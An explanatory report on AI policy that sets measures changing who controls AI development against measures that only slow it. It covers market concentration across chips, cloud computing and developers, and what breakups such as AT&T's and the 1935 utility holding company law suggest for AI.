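# Policies that change who controls AI development, compared with policies that only slow it

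## What is the difference between changing who controls AI and slowing it down?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, taxes, subsidies, court orders and company rules that shape how people build and use AI systems. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models. Their work takes large amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, which few organisations can afford. Some policies would make this work slower, more expensive or more careful but leave it with the same companies, under the same governments. Others would change who makes the decisions, for instance by putting a developer under new owners or giving an outside body a veto over what it builds.

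A policy's strictness does not determine whether it changes who controls AI development, because even a very strict policy can leave the same people in control and a fairly light one can transfer control to others.

### Two kinds of remedy in antitrust law

Antitrust law has long made a similar distinction. When a court finds that a company has abused its position, it can impose a structural remedy, which changes the company's ownership or boundaries, usually by forced sale, or a behavioural remedy, which sets rules for its conduct but leaves it whole. For example, a court might order a company that rents out cloud computing and also trains AI models to rent chips to rival developers on the same terms its own model team gets. The company would still gain by serving those rivals badly, so a regulator would have to keep watching. A forced sale of the cloud business would remove that motive,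 provided the new owner has no model of its own to favour.

The forced sale has a drawback, according to the formal model of AI markets in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). In the model, a supplier can shut rivals out of something they need. Structural separation (a rule that bars one company from operating at both stages of the supply chain) eliminates the incentive to do this, but also the savings that come from doing both jobs in one firm. The paper therefore ranks separation as a last resort, behind obligations on conduct that a regulator would impose when a company meets several risk criteria together. This ranking is based on preserving the incentive to innovate, so someone whose main worry is concentrated power could accept the whole model and still choose the forced sale.

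### The terms and the test

Most AI policy lies outside antitrust, so this report needs broader terms. A *structural measure* is a policy or institutional change that alters who owns or supplies AI development, who may enter it, or who can make binding decisions about it. A *marginal measure* changes the cost, speed or conduct of development but leaves the same parties in control. A *slowing measure* is a marginal measure whose main effect is to slow development, such as a pause or a moratorium. "Marginal" refers only to a measure's effect on control, so a ten-year worldwide pause would be marginal even though it would matter a great deal.

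Four questions sort one from the other, and a yes to any of them makes a measure structural:

1. Does it change who owns the developers? A forced sale does.
2. Does it change who controls their inputs, above all compute?
3. Does it change who can enter the field? A new public laboratory does, and so does a licence that only large firms can afford.
4. Does it change who has a binding vote or veto? A golden share, which lets its holder block named decisions whatever the share is worth, would count. A right to be consulted would not.

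A one-year moratorium fails the test because the legislature uses a power it already had, and nobody has gained a lasting say when the year ends. A licensing regime passes on the veto question, even if its supporters want it purely for safety, because an agency gains the power to block each new model before release. A policy can also pass the test while concentrating power, as nationalising every developer would on the ownership question.

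*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict activities from policies that enable them, and scores each text against five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. This is useful for a legislator comparing bills, but it does not separate policies by whether they change who controls AI. It groups a moratorium with a forced sale, because both restrict, and a tax break for an existing data centre owner with a new public laboratory, because both enable.

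### A worked example

Suppose that five developers hold all the compute in a market, with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs up to 10,000, the value for a single firm with everything. Here it is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. Four policies then have these effects:

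| Policy | Shares afterwards (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's compute | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| Impose a fixed compliance cost that drives out the smallest | 33.3, 27.8, 22.2, 16.7 | about 2,654 |
| Split the largest developer into two equal firms | 25, 20, 15, 15, 15, 10 | 1,800 |
| Add a public laboratory with a quarter of the original total | 24, 20, 20, 16, 12, 8 | 1,840 |

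Halving everyone's compute would only slow AI development. It could slow it substantially, but it would not change the index, because everyone's share of compute would stay the same.

A compliance cost that is the same for every developer can concentrate control of AI, because it is three times as high per chip for a firm with 10 percent of the chips as for one with 30 percent. If the smallest firm gives up and its chips leave the market, or go to the remaining firms in proportion to their size, the concentration index rises to about 2,654. If the largest firm buys all of them, the shares become 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent and the index reaches 2,850. Carvão and colleagues list the entrenchment of incumbents among the known risks of poorly designed rules, but only empirical evidence can show how often safety rules cause it.

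The split and the public laboratory lower the index by similar amounts, but the split leaves total compute at 100 units, while the laboratory raises it to 125. The laboratory therefore spreads control but also adds resources for AI development, so it may well speed development up.

The figure of 1,800 also assumes that the two halves stay apart. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a model in which they might not. In it, a leading firm learns from its users, and what it has learned loses value over time. When the rate of learning exceeds the rate of decay by a factor of about 1.5, the market drifts towards monopoly without any misconduct, and firms that courts have broken up consolidate again. The paper proposes making leading firms share user feedback data with rivals. This result comes from a model and depends on how strong the feedback from users really is,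 but it is a reason to read the third row of the table as the immediate effect of a split, which may not last.

### What the index leaves out

An index of developers does not measure whether they depend on the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that several applications are not real competition if they all depend on the same cloud, chips or model. In the example, suppose the developers with 25 and 20 percent rent all their chips from the largest. The developer index is still 2,250, but the shares by chip ownership are 75, 15 and 10 percent, which gives an index of 5,950.

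The HHI does not measure votes or vetoes. If a government took a golden share in each of the five companies, the index would stay at 2,250 although one actor could now stop any of them. It would also stay the same if half of each company's stock went to a public fund, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) criticizes that proposal from the left. The index also does not measure the state's own power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on constitutional design to propose checks on both companies and governments, including oversight bodies with subpoena power and expiry dates on any decision-making authority that people give to AI systems. Such checks could matter more than splitting up the largest firm, but they would not change the HHI.

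The index is useful for showing that pace and concentration are separate quantities, but it is poorly suited to ranking policies, so the four questions are needed for that.

### The case for taking slowing seriously

Many people treat *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, as the start of the modern debate on slowing AI. Grace (2022) wrote for readers who feared that advanced AI could kill everyone but had dismissed any attempt to slow it down. She used "slowing" broadly, to cover reducing the general rate of progress, shifting effort from dangerous work to safer work, and halting particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety.

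Grace used a simple game to challenge the belief that rivalry makes restraint irrational. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so it always pays to build. She then added a chance that any building destroys everything. If that chance is 50 percent, each player's best move is to do whatever the other does. When the other player holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. When the other player builds, building loses six units on average and holding back loses ten. If the chance of ruin is under 45 percent, building is better regardless of what the rival does, and if it is over 90 percent, holding back is better regardless. Grace says the parameters are made up, but the game does show that "they will build it anyway" can't settle whether to build without an estimate of the danger.

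Her other arguments are more practical. Societies already hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, for safety or ethical reasons. Even a couple of years' delay would give time for safety research, and for politics and public opinion to change. And a clumsy regulator can still slow a field down, because obstructing it takes less understanding than steering it. That last argument seems right, and it gives slowing measures a real advantage over structural ones. They would probably still slow development if they were badly designed, while a bad break-up may hand power to the wrong people. She also guessed, without much evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent slowdown. If so, the slowdown would depend on control staying with a small number of people.

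Her conclusion was modest. She could "go either way" on near-term interventions, tentatively favoured them, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

### The case for redirecting power

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) give the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give the doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the aim should be to steer AI away from consolidating power, not to slow its improvement or its spread. They reject pauses on research, moratoria on data centres and federal screening of frontier models because, in their view,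 all three treat a social problem as a technical one.

They support this by pointing to Chinese developers who give away capable models, which they think shows that a pledge to scale back deployment is futile. The example is evidence against restraint by one country alone, but it doesn't apply to the case Grace had in mind, in which rivals hold back together because each sees the danger to itself.

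The deeper disagreement is about where the danger lies. In an earlier essay, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society, and see the companies' talk of catastrophic risk as more marketing than principle. If they are right, a pause would not address the main problem. But if an advanced system would be dangerous no matter who controlled it, changing its owners would not help much, though having more time might.

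Their programme is also less structural than their language suggests. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, higher taxes on profits, and a tax on AI computation. These measures would leave the same people in charge with less money. Stronger antitrust enforcement is structural only if it ends in something like a forced sale. Giving directors a duty to stakeholders beyond the majority shareholders would give those stakeholders a binding say only if they could enforce it. The most clearly structural proposal is public AI, meaning systems that public bodies develop under public control.

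### Building capacity and waiting

The lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock accept neither programme in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They argue from four assumptions: AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable; and governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing. Their proposals include reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at the laboratories and hiring experts. The burden on companies would be small. By their account, an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

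None of these measures passes the four-part test on the day it takes effect, but they prepare for a shift of power by letting the state take a binding say later if it needs one. Winter and Bullock see the risk in this and deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also acknowledge that one might want the executive to have these same powers in a true emergency.

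Waiting has a drawback that Carvão and colleagues do not fully address in their essay. They cite the Collingridge dilemma: early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and by the time the effects are clear, it has become entrenched. Better-informed officials can do more about the lack of knowledge than about the entrenchment, and a forced sale or a public competitor may be harder to bring about in five years than it is now.

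### How the categories mix

A policy meant only to slow AI development can also change who controls it, and vice versa. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the redistribution of compute and the overall pace of progress as separate goals. One of its examples is an annual quota on AI chip production, which would slow the field but would not by itself let a government choose who gets the chips. However, the quota would probably raise prices, which could push out buyers who already struggle to pay and so unintentionally shift power away from them.

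The other is a "compute reserve". Governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market value, then resell them or lease out capacity on them. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and, if progress looks too fast, fills only half of each order and holds back the rest for at least another six months. The reserve is structural because it changes who controls the main input, but it does this in order to slow development. The paper warns that it may give excessive power to the states or officials who run it.

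Some campaigners want to slow data centre construction as a way to change who controls AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described her bill with Senator Sanders as a slowing measure, telling Democracy Now! viewers that it would "hit the brakes" on new construction until Congress had dealt with several of AI's harms. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) supports the same moratorium, but as the only available leverage for forcing democratic control over AI. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* likewise describes the contest as one about power, not progress, and cites the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to pauses in construction.

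Leverage of this kind depends on the ban holding. Schneier and Sanders report that local opposition has mostly stopped early, speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, and that the companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals. In Saline township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and the project is going ahead.

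## Who holds influence over AI development now, and how secure is their position?

OpenAI's partnership with Oracle in Saline is typical of the industry, because OpenAI rents most of the computers it uses. The companies that own those computers buy many of their chips from the American designer Nvidia, which has a Taiwanese company make them on Dutch machines. Each supplier in this chain can obstruct the companies that depend on it, and governments can obstruct all of them.

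### Chips and the machines that make them

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the equipment for printing the smallest circuits on chips. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) puts the price at up to $200 million a machine. ASML can choose which chipmakers to supply first, although the Dutch government can forbid a sale. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, held 58.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2022. Only Samsung made similarly small, powerful chips, so an AI company that lost its place in TSMC's queue would have had one other option.

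Estimates from 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors used in AI at 80 to 95 percent, but they left out the other kinds of chip that some companies design for themselves. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google owns around 25 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of that runs on Google's own designs, so the Google-designed chips that Google owns make up roughly 19 percent of the total. That leaves at most about 81 percent for Nvidia, and less after counting Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

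Nvidia can still charge high prices. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the company kept 74.8 percent of its revenue after the direct costs of production. It can also decide who gets chips first when they are scarce, and it has reserved much of what a rival would need. Its commitments to suppliers, which it would still owe if demand fell, rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with multiyear memory contracts accounting for most of the latest increase.

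The company also depends on a few large customers. According to Epoch AI's account of its disclosures, four or five buyers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The largest cloud companies still accounted for 56 percent of that revenue in the latest quarter, although sales to everyone else are growing much faster.

Nvidia's board seems to have final authority over the company. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the board accepted the resignation of co-founder and longtime chief executive Jensen Huang over his personal conduct and ruled out his return.

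### Cloud computing

Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The three largest providers' share of cloud sales, which include much besides AI, has instead fallen over the past year. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, or 61 percent together. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 63 percent a year earlier and 61 percent in 2023. Two AI developers have also joined the ten largest providers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists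 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at 3 percent and Anthropic at 2 percent.

A cloud company decides how much capacity a customer gets and on what terms, and leaving is expensive. Narechania and Sitaraman describe customers who would have to rework their systems, hire new developers and pay a fee to take their data out. Some businesses have said that a 20 percent discount elsewhere would not persuade them to switch. The biggest AI developers have more bargaining power because they rent from several cloud companies at once.

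The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) with the list of suppliers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 | Google |
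| OpenAI | about 1.7 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | at least 1 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 1 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | xAI |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the roughest, because Google and Meta also use their chips for other things. Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then in operation.

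Developers can even depend on direct rivals for compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want more compute of their own, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions Anthropic's plan to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Anthropic would not have to rent those chips, but it would still need Google for the next generation.

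### Capital and cross-holdings

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. Not all of this is for AI, but Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, so these four companies probably account for most of that spending. They can decide how much computing capacity exists, and therefore how far the developers that rent it from them can grow. They are close to the limit of what they can spend, since capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits.

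OpenAI and Anthropic also need outside investors, and some of those investors are their suppliers. For example, NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, more than five times the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had at the end of that year. Reuters reported that Nvidia then joined Amazon and SoftBank in a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and part of that reaches Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Amazon is also both an investor and a supplier, because OpenAI signed up as its cloud customer in February 2026.

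A calculation shows why a chip company might like such a deal. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia has then acquired $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion in cash and recorded $10 billion in sales. But if other customers would have bought the same chips at the same price, the shares have cost it the full $10 billion.

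In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) see nothing unusual in such investments. They write that capital comes from businesses that have already succeeded, that no large investor owns or controls OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict as often as they cooperate. That is a fair point about formal control, but a developer that gets both cash and chips from one company would find it hard to refuse that company much. Having several suppliers protects against this, but so far only the largest developers have managed it.

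### Developers, staff and users

Developers choose which models to build and who may use them. If a company keeps its model closed, other businesses can reach it only through that company's interface, on terms the company can change. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share is rising. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that, world chip production would limit their growth.

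Skilled researchers have influence because few people can do their work. Pay is a rough measure of this, and Goldstein and Salib cite rumoured packages of $100 million from Meta for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher at that level can demand resources or leave with valuable knowledge. But anyone who leaves and still wants to train a frontier model needs a great deal of compute, which mostly means joining another of the same few companies.

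Developers also need a way to reach users. OpenAI built its own, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Google and Microsoft can put their models into search, operating systems and office software that people already use. US courts have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and parts of online advertising. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how a company with this reach can set rules for account suspension, data retention and permitted research that the people affected have little chance to negotiate.

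### States

Governments can license, buy or forbid at every one of these points. US export controls, for example, have probably contributed to China's small and shrinking share of AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Nvidia's latest sales forecast assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China.

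A government can also pressure a company it buys from, as the US Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic, or one it partly owns. The United States became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more influence than their size would suggest, because ASML has to obey Dutch law and TSMC has to obey Taiwanese law.

### Is the concentration built into the technology?

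Narechania and Sitaraman think that much of the current influence over AI development is secure. Data centres cost so much that few companies can build them, and software developers prefer to write for the largest clouds, which then attract more customers. Training a model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. Narechania had earlier argued that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

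Economists write this condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are the parts of the total output Q that two firms would produce. In the simplest case, training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm then pays F + cQ, while two firms that each train a model pay 2F + cQ in total, which is F more whatever the output.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost, F, matters only relative to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion and two firms for $7 billion. In this simple version, the market would still meet the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, but a second firm would add only a sixth to the total cost, and it could afford to train its own model if prices held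 up.

The cost of training a competitive model also falls for a company that is willing to wait. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. A company can also spend much less by staying slightly behind the leader, because performance grows as a small power of compute. If that power were 0.1, doubling performance would take 1,024 times the compute, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79 percent of its performance.

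They also doubt that a large user base protects the leader. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. This depends more on good problems than on records of what users typed. If that remains true, it weakens the prediction in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that learning from users would cause a divided market to consolidate again.

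Their last argument is that some market power may be useful. According to the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, companies innovate most when they have enough competition to push them and enough profit to reward them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be close to that point. This argument is about the speed of innovation, though, and a reader who shares Grace's fears might see faster innovation as a drawback. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with such fears but treat them as a separate question.

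### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The best evidence for Goldstein and Salib comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that others can run and modify them. They put these models about six months behind the frontier, and Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 was about four months. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so companies in a country with about 5 percent of the world's AI compute have stayed close to the leaders. (The figure covers chips they own, and they may rent others abroad.)

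But customers have paid a great deal for the newest models' four-month lead over free ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although free models were available. Rapid imitation has not yet made the newest models cheap commodities. If progress speeds up, a four-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability.

The lead also changes often. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first on its index in early September 2026, and a newer Anthropic model led alone by the end of the month. Goldstein and Salib name four companies that could have claimed to have the best model at some point in recent years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. No single company has a secure lead, but the group of leading companies has changed less than the ranking within it. The newest of the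 four, xAI, now rents one of its main data centres to a rival, although it is expanding another.

The $725 billion of capital spending mostly supports Narechania and Sitaraman's position. The money goes into data centres and chips, which Goldstein and Salib leave out of their analysis but agree are more concentrated than models. Together with OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill, it also suggests that $1 billion is too low an estimate of the cost of staying at the frontier. Much of that bill is the running cost of answering users' questions, but it also covers research and the many experiments behind each finished model.

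Nvidia's position is less certain. Its profit margin is high, but it expects a fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. Google now sells its chips to other data-centre operators, and Amazon supplies its own chips to Anthropic. But these competitors already dominate cloud computing, so if they succeed, Nvidia will lose influence to companies that already have a lot of it.

I would therefore not expect any one of these companies to be safe, but the hyperscalers as a group look hard to displace.

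### What each reading implies for policy

If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, governments should act early, because delay gives the leading companies longer to entrench themselves. Antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, so Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that shape the market in advance, including structural separation, equal access for competitors, public options and user-owned firms. They think open-weight models would not be enough, because these models need the same chips and cloud services.

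Goldstein and Salib argue that governments should leave the market for models alone for now. They think the worst choice would be to treat AI as a public utility with regulated prices, since nobody knows which line of research deserves the money. They also doubt that a public laboratory could win a race against private ones, though they would support one with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. They recommend ordinary regulation for the dangers of AI.

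Since their case covers only models, it gives little reason to oppose a structural measure aimed at chips or cloud computing. It also leaves open who should decide what AI companies build. In one of their scenarios for 2045, competition keeps prices down, and four AI companies have no market power and earn profit margins of about 1 percent. Yet each takes in $10 trillion a year, and together they have automated about 6 percent of the world economy. To give anyone outside the four companies a binding say over what they build, a government would still need a different measure, such as a veto or public ownership.

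## Would breaking up or separating companies change who controls AI?

Governments have three established ways to limit what one company owns. A court can force a company to sell a business after ruling that it holds an illegal monopoly, a legislature can ban companies from owning two stages of a supply chain, and a competition authority can stop a company from buying another. These measures would shift control over AI by very different amounts. American judges have recently been unwilling to order large technology companies to sell businesses.

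### What each tool would do to Google

Google is a good example of what a breakup could change, because it designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models, and owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute.

In the United States, a forced sale begins with a lawsuit under the Sherman Act of 1890. The government must define a market, show that the company has monopoly power in it, and prove that the company won or kept that power by excluding rivals and not just by having a better product. The judge then holds a separate trial to decide the remedy. If the judge orders a sale, the company must find a buyer or spin the business off into a new company, whose shares go to the original company's shareholders.

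If a court ordered Google to sell its cloud business with all its data centres, the buyer would own about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Compute would be as concentrated as before, or more so if the buyer were another hyperscaler. If Google had to spin off its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, the laboratory would have its own board but no chips. It would have to rent all its compute and raise the money to pay for it, probably from the companies that already supply and finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

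A spin-off might not change who has the final say, either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry extra votes. If the new company had the same classes of share, they would control it too. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller likewise kept a large stake in each of its successors.

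| Measure | What would change | What would stay concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the cloud business and its data centres | Google would have to rent compute from the new owner | A quarter of the world's AI compute, in one company |
| Spin-off of the model laboratory | The laboratory would choose its own suppliers | Compute, and possibly the founders' votes |
| Division of the data centres between two unrelated owners | Google's contribution to the HHI for compute would fall from 625 to about 313 | The supply of chips and chipmaking machines |
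| A block on Google's next acquisition | The target would stay independent | Everything Google already owns |

A statutory ban on owning two stages would reach every large company without anyone having to prove that any of them had broken the law. Congress would define the two businesses, set a size threshold and give companies a deadline to choose between them. The AI Now Institute, with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed a rule of this kind in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023). The rule would bar the dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a financial interest in, large commercial AI systems. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) that cloud computing should be treated as essential infrastructure that must serve all customers fairly, and should be separated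 from its owners' other businesses.

Without the words "financial interest", Amazon and Google could keep their stakes in Anthropic, and the ban would mostly affect laboratories that a cloud company owns outright. A ban without a size threshold would hit SpaceX and Anthropic, two newer competitors now among the ten largest cloud providers, along with the incumbents. Even with both provisions, the three largest cloud companies would keep the same share of the cloud market. They would lose their reason to favour their own models, but developers would still need those companies.

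Congress has come fairly close to passing a general rule of this sort once. In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee narrowly approved the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have barred the largest online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The full House never voted on it.

### How the breakup of AT&T worked

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) once owned most of the US telephone system, including local lines, long-distance lines, an equipment manufacturer and the research laboratory Bell Labs. A 1956 court decree required AT&T to license its patents but did not break it up. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again. A rival long-distance company such as MCI could reach most customers only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T could give it worse connections in ways that regulators struggled to detect. An AI developer that rents chips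 from a competitor is in a similar position.

AT&T and the department settled in January 1982, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones, and kept the long-distance business, the manufacturer and Bell Labs. The regional companies no longer had a long-distance service to favour. The settlement also barred them from starting one and required them to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms, so it combined a structural remedy with rules on conduct. Judge Harold Greene supervised those rules for about twelve years. Each regional company still had a near-monopoly on local calls in its territory.

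AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to around half by the mid-1990s, and long-distance prices fell steeply. But it is hard to say how much of the price drop came from the breakup, because regulators were also cutting the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies and recovering the money through higher monthly charges for phone lines. William Taylor and Lester Taylor argued in *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States* (1993) that the lower fees accounted for the entire price drop.

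The evidence on innovation is more favourable. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that US inventors' patenting in telecommunications rose by about 19 percent after the breakup. The increase came from companies outside the Bell system, and their inventions were also more diverse, as one would expect if AT&T had been keeping other inventors out of the market. However, patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, and regulators had begun opening the equipment market to competitors before 1984.

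The separation itself did not last. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and let the regional companies enter long distance once they had opened their own networks to rivals. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought two other regional companies, Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. SBC bought AT&T in 2005, took its name, and bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic and NYNEX became the core of Verizon, and Qwest bought the seventh company, US West. Twenty-two years after the breakup, the new AT&T owned four of the seven regional companies and the old long-distance network.

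*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* predicts that AI companies would recombine after a breakup because of what they learn from users. AT&T's pieces did recombine, but mainly because Congress changed the law and regulators approved the mergers. Those mergers did not restore the old monopoly, since mobile and cable companies had become serious competitors by then and the equipment business stayed separate. The breakup gave new companies about two decades to establish themselves, and in a field that moves as fast as AI, even a temporary separation might be worthwhile.

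### A breakup ordered by Congress

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 dealt with companies that controlled electricity and gas suppliers through layers of other companies. If half the shares in a company are enough to control it, an investor who owns half of the top company in a chain of four, each owning half of the next, controls the bottom one while owning only a sixteenth of its value (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Many groups stretched control further by selling bonds and non-voting shares to the public. By 1932 eight groups controlled almost three quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry, and that year the collapse of Samuel Insull's group ruined many small investors.

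Under section 11 of the Act, which its opponents called the "death sentence", each group could generally keep only one connected regional system and the businesses that supported it. It could have no more than two layers of holding companies above a local utility. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined each group and decided what it had to give up, without needing to show that the group had abused its position. Companies could propose their own plans, and many gave their existing investors shares in the local utilities.

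Breaking up utility holding companies under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 took about twenty years. The companies challenged the law in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold its main breakup provisions until 1946. According to the US Energy Information Administration's 1993 history of the Act, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The local utilities remained monopolies under state regulation, so the Act changed who owned them without giving customers a choice of supplier.

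Congress repealed the Act in 2005, after utilities and investors had argued for years that it discouraged investment and that other regulators could protect consumers. Large mergers across state lines followed, such as Duke Energy's with Progress Energy in 2012. Still, the restriction lasted seventy years, far longer than the separation of AT&T. One likely reason is that it applied to the whole industry and a permanent agency enforced it, while AT&T's decree applied to one set of companies and was overseen by one judge.

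A similar law for AI could address the cross-holdings between chip companies, clouds and developers, which an ordinary monopoly case might never reach. Congress would have to pass it over the opposition of some of the richest companies in the world. Electricity companies also lobbied hard against the earlier law, and its "death sentence" clause survived in the Senate by a single vote.

### Why Microsoft and Google stayed whole

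In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for its Windows operating system and one for its other software. A federal appeals court reversed that order in 2001, although it agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. To hold a company liable, a court needs to find only that its conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly power. For a breakup, the appeals court wanted clearer proof of a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

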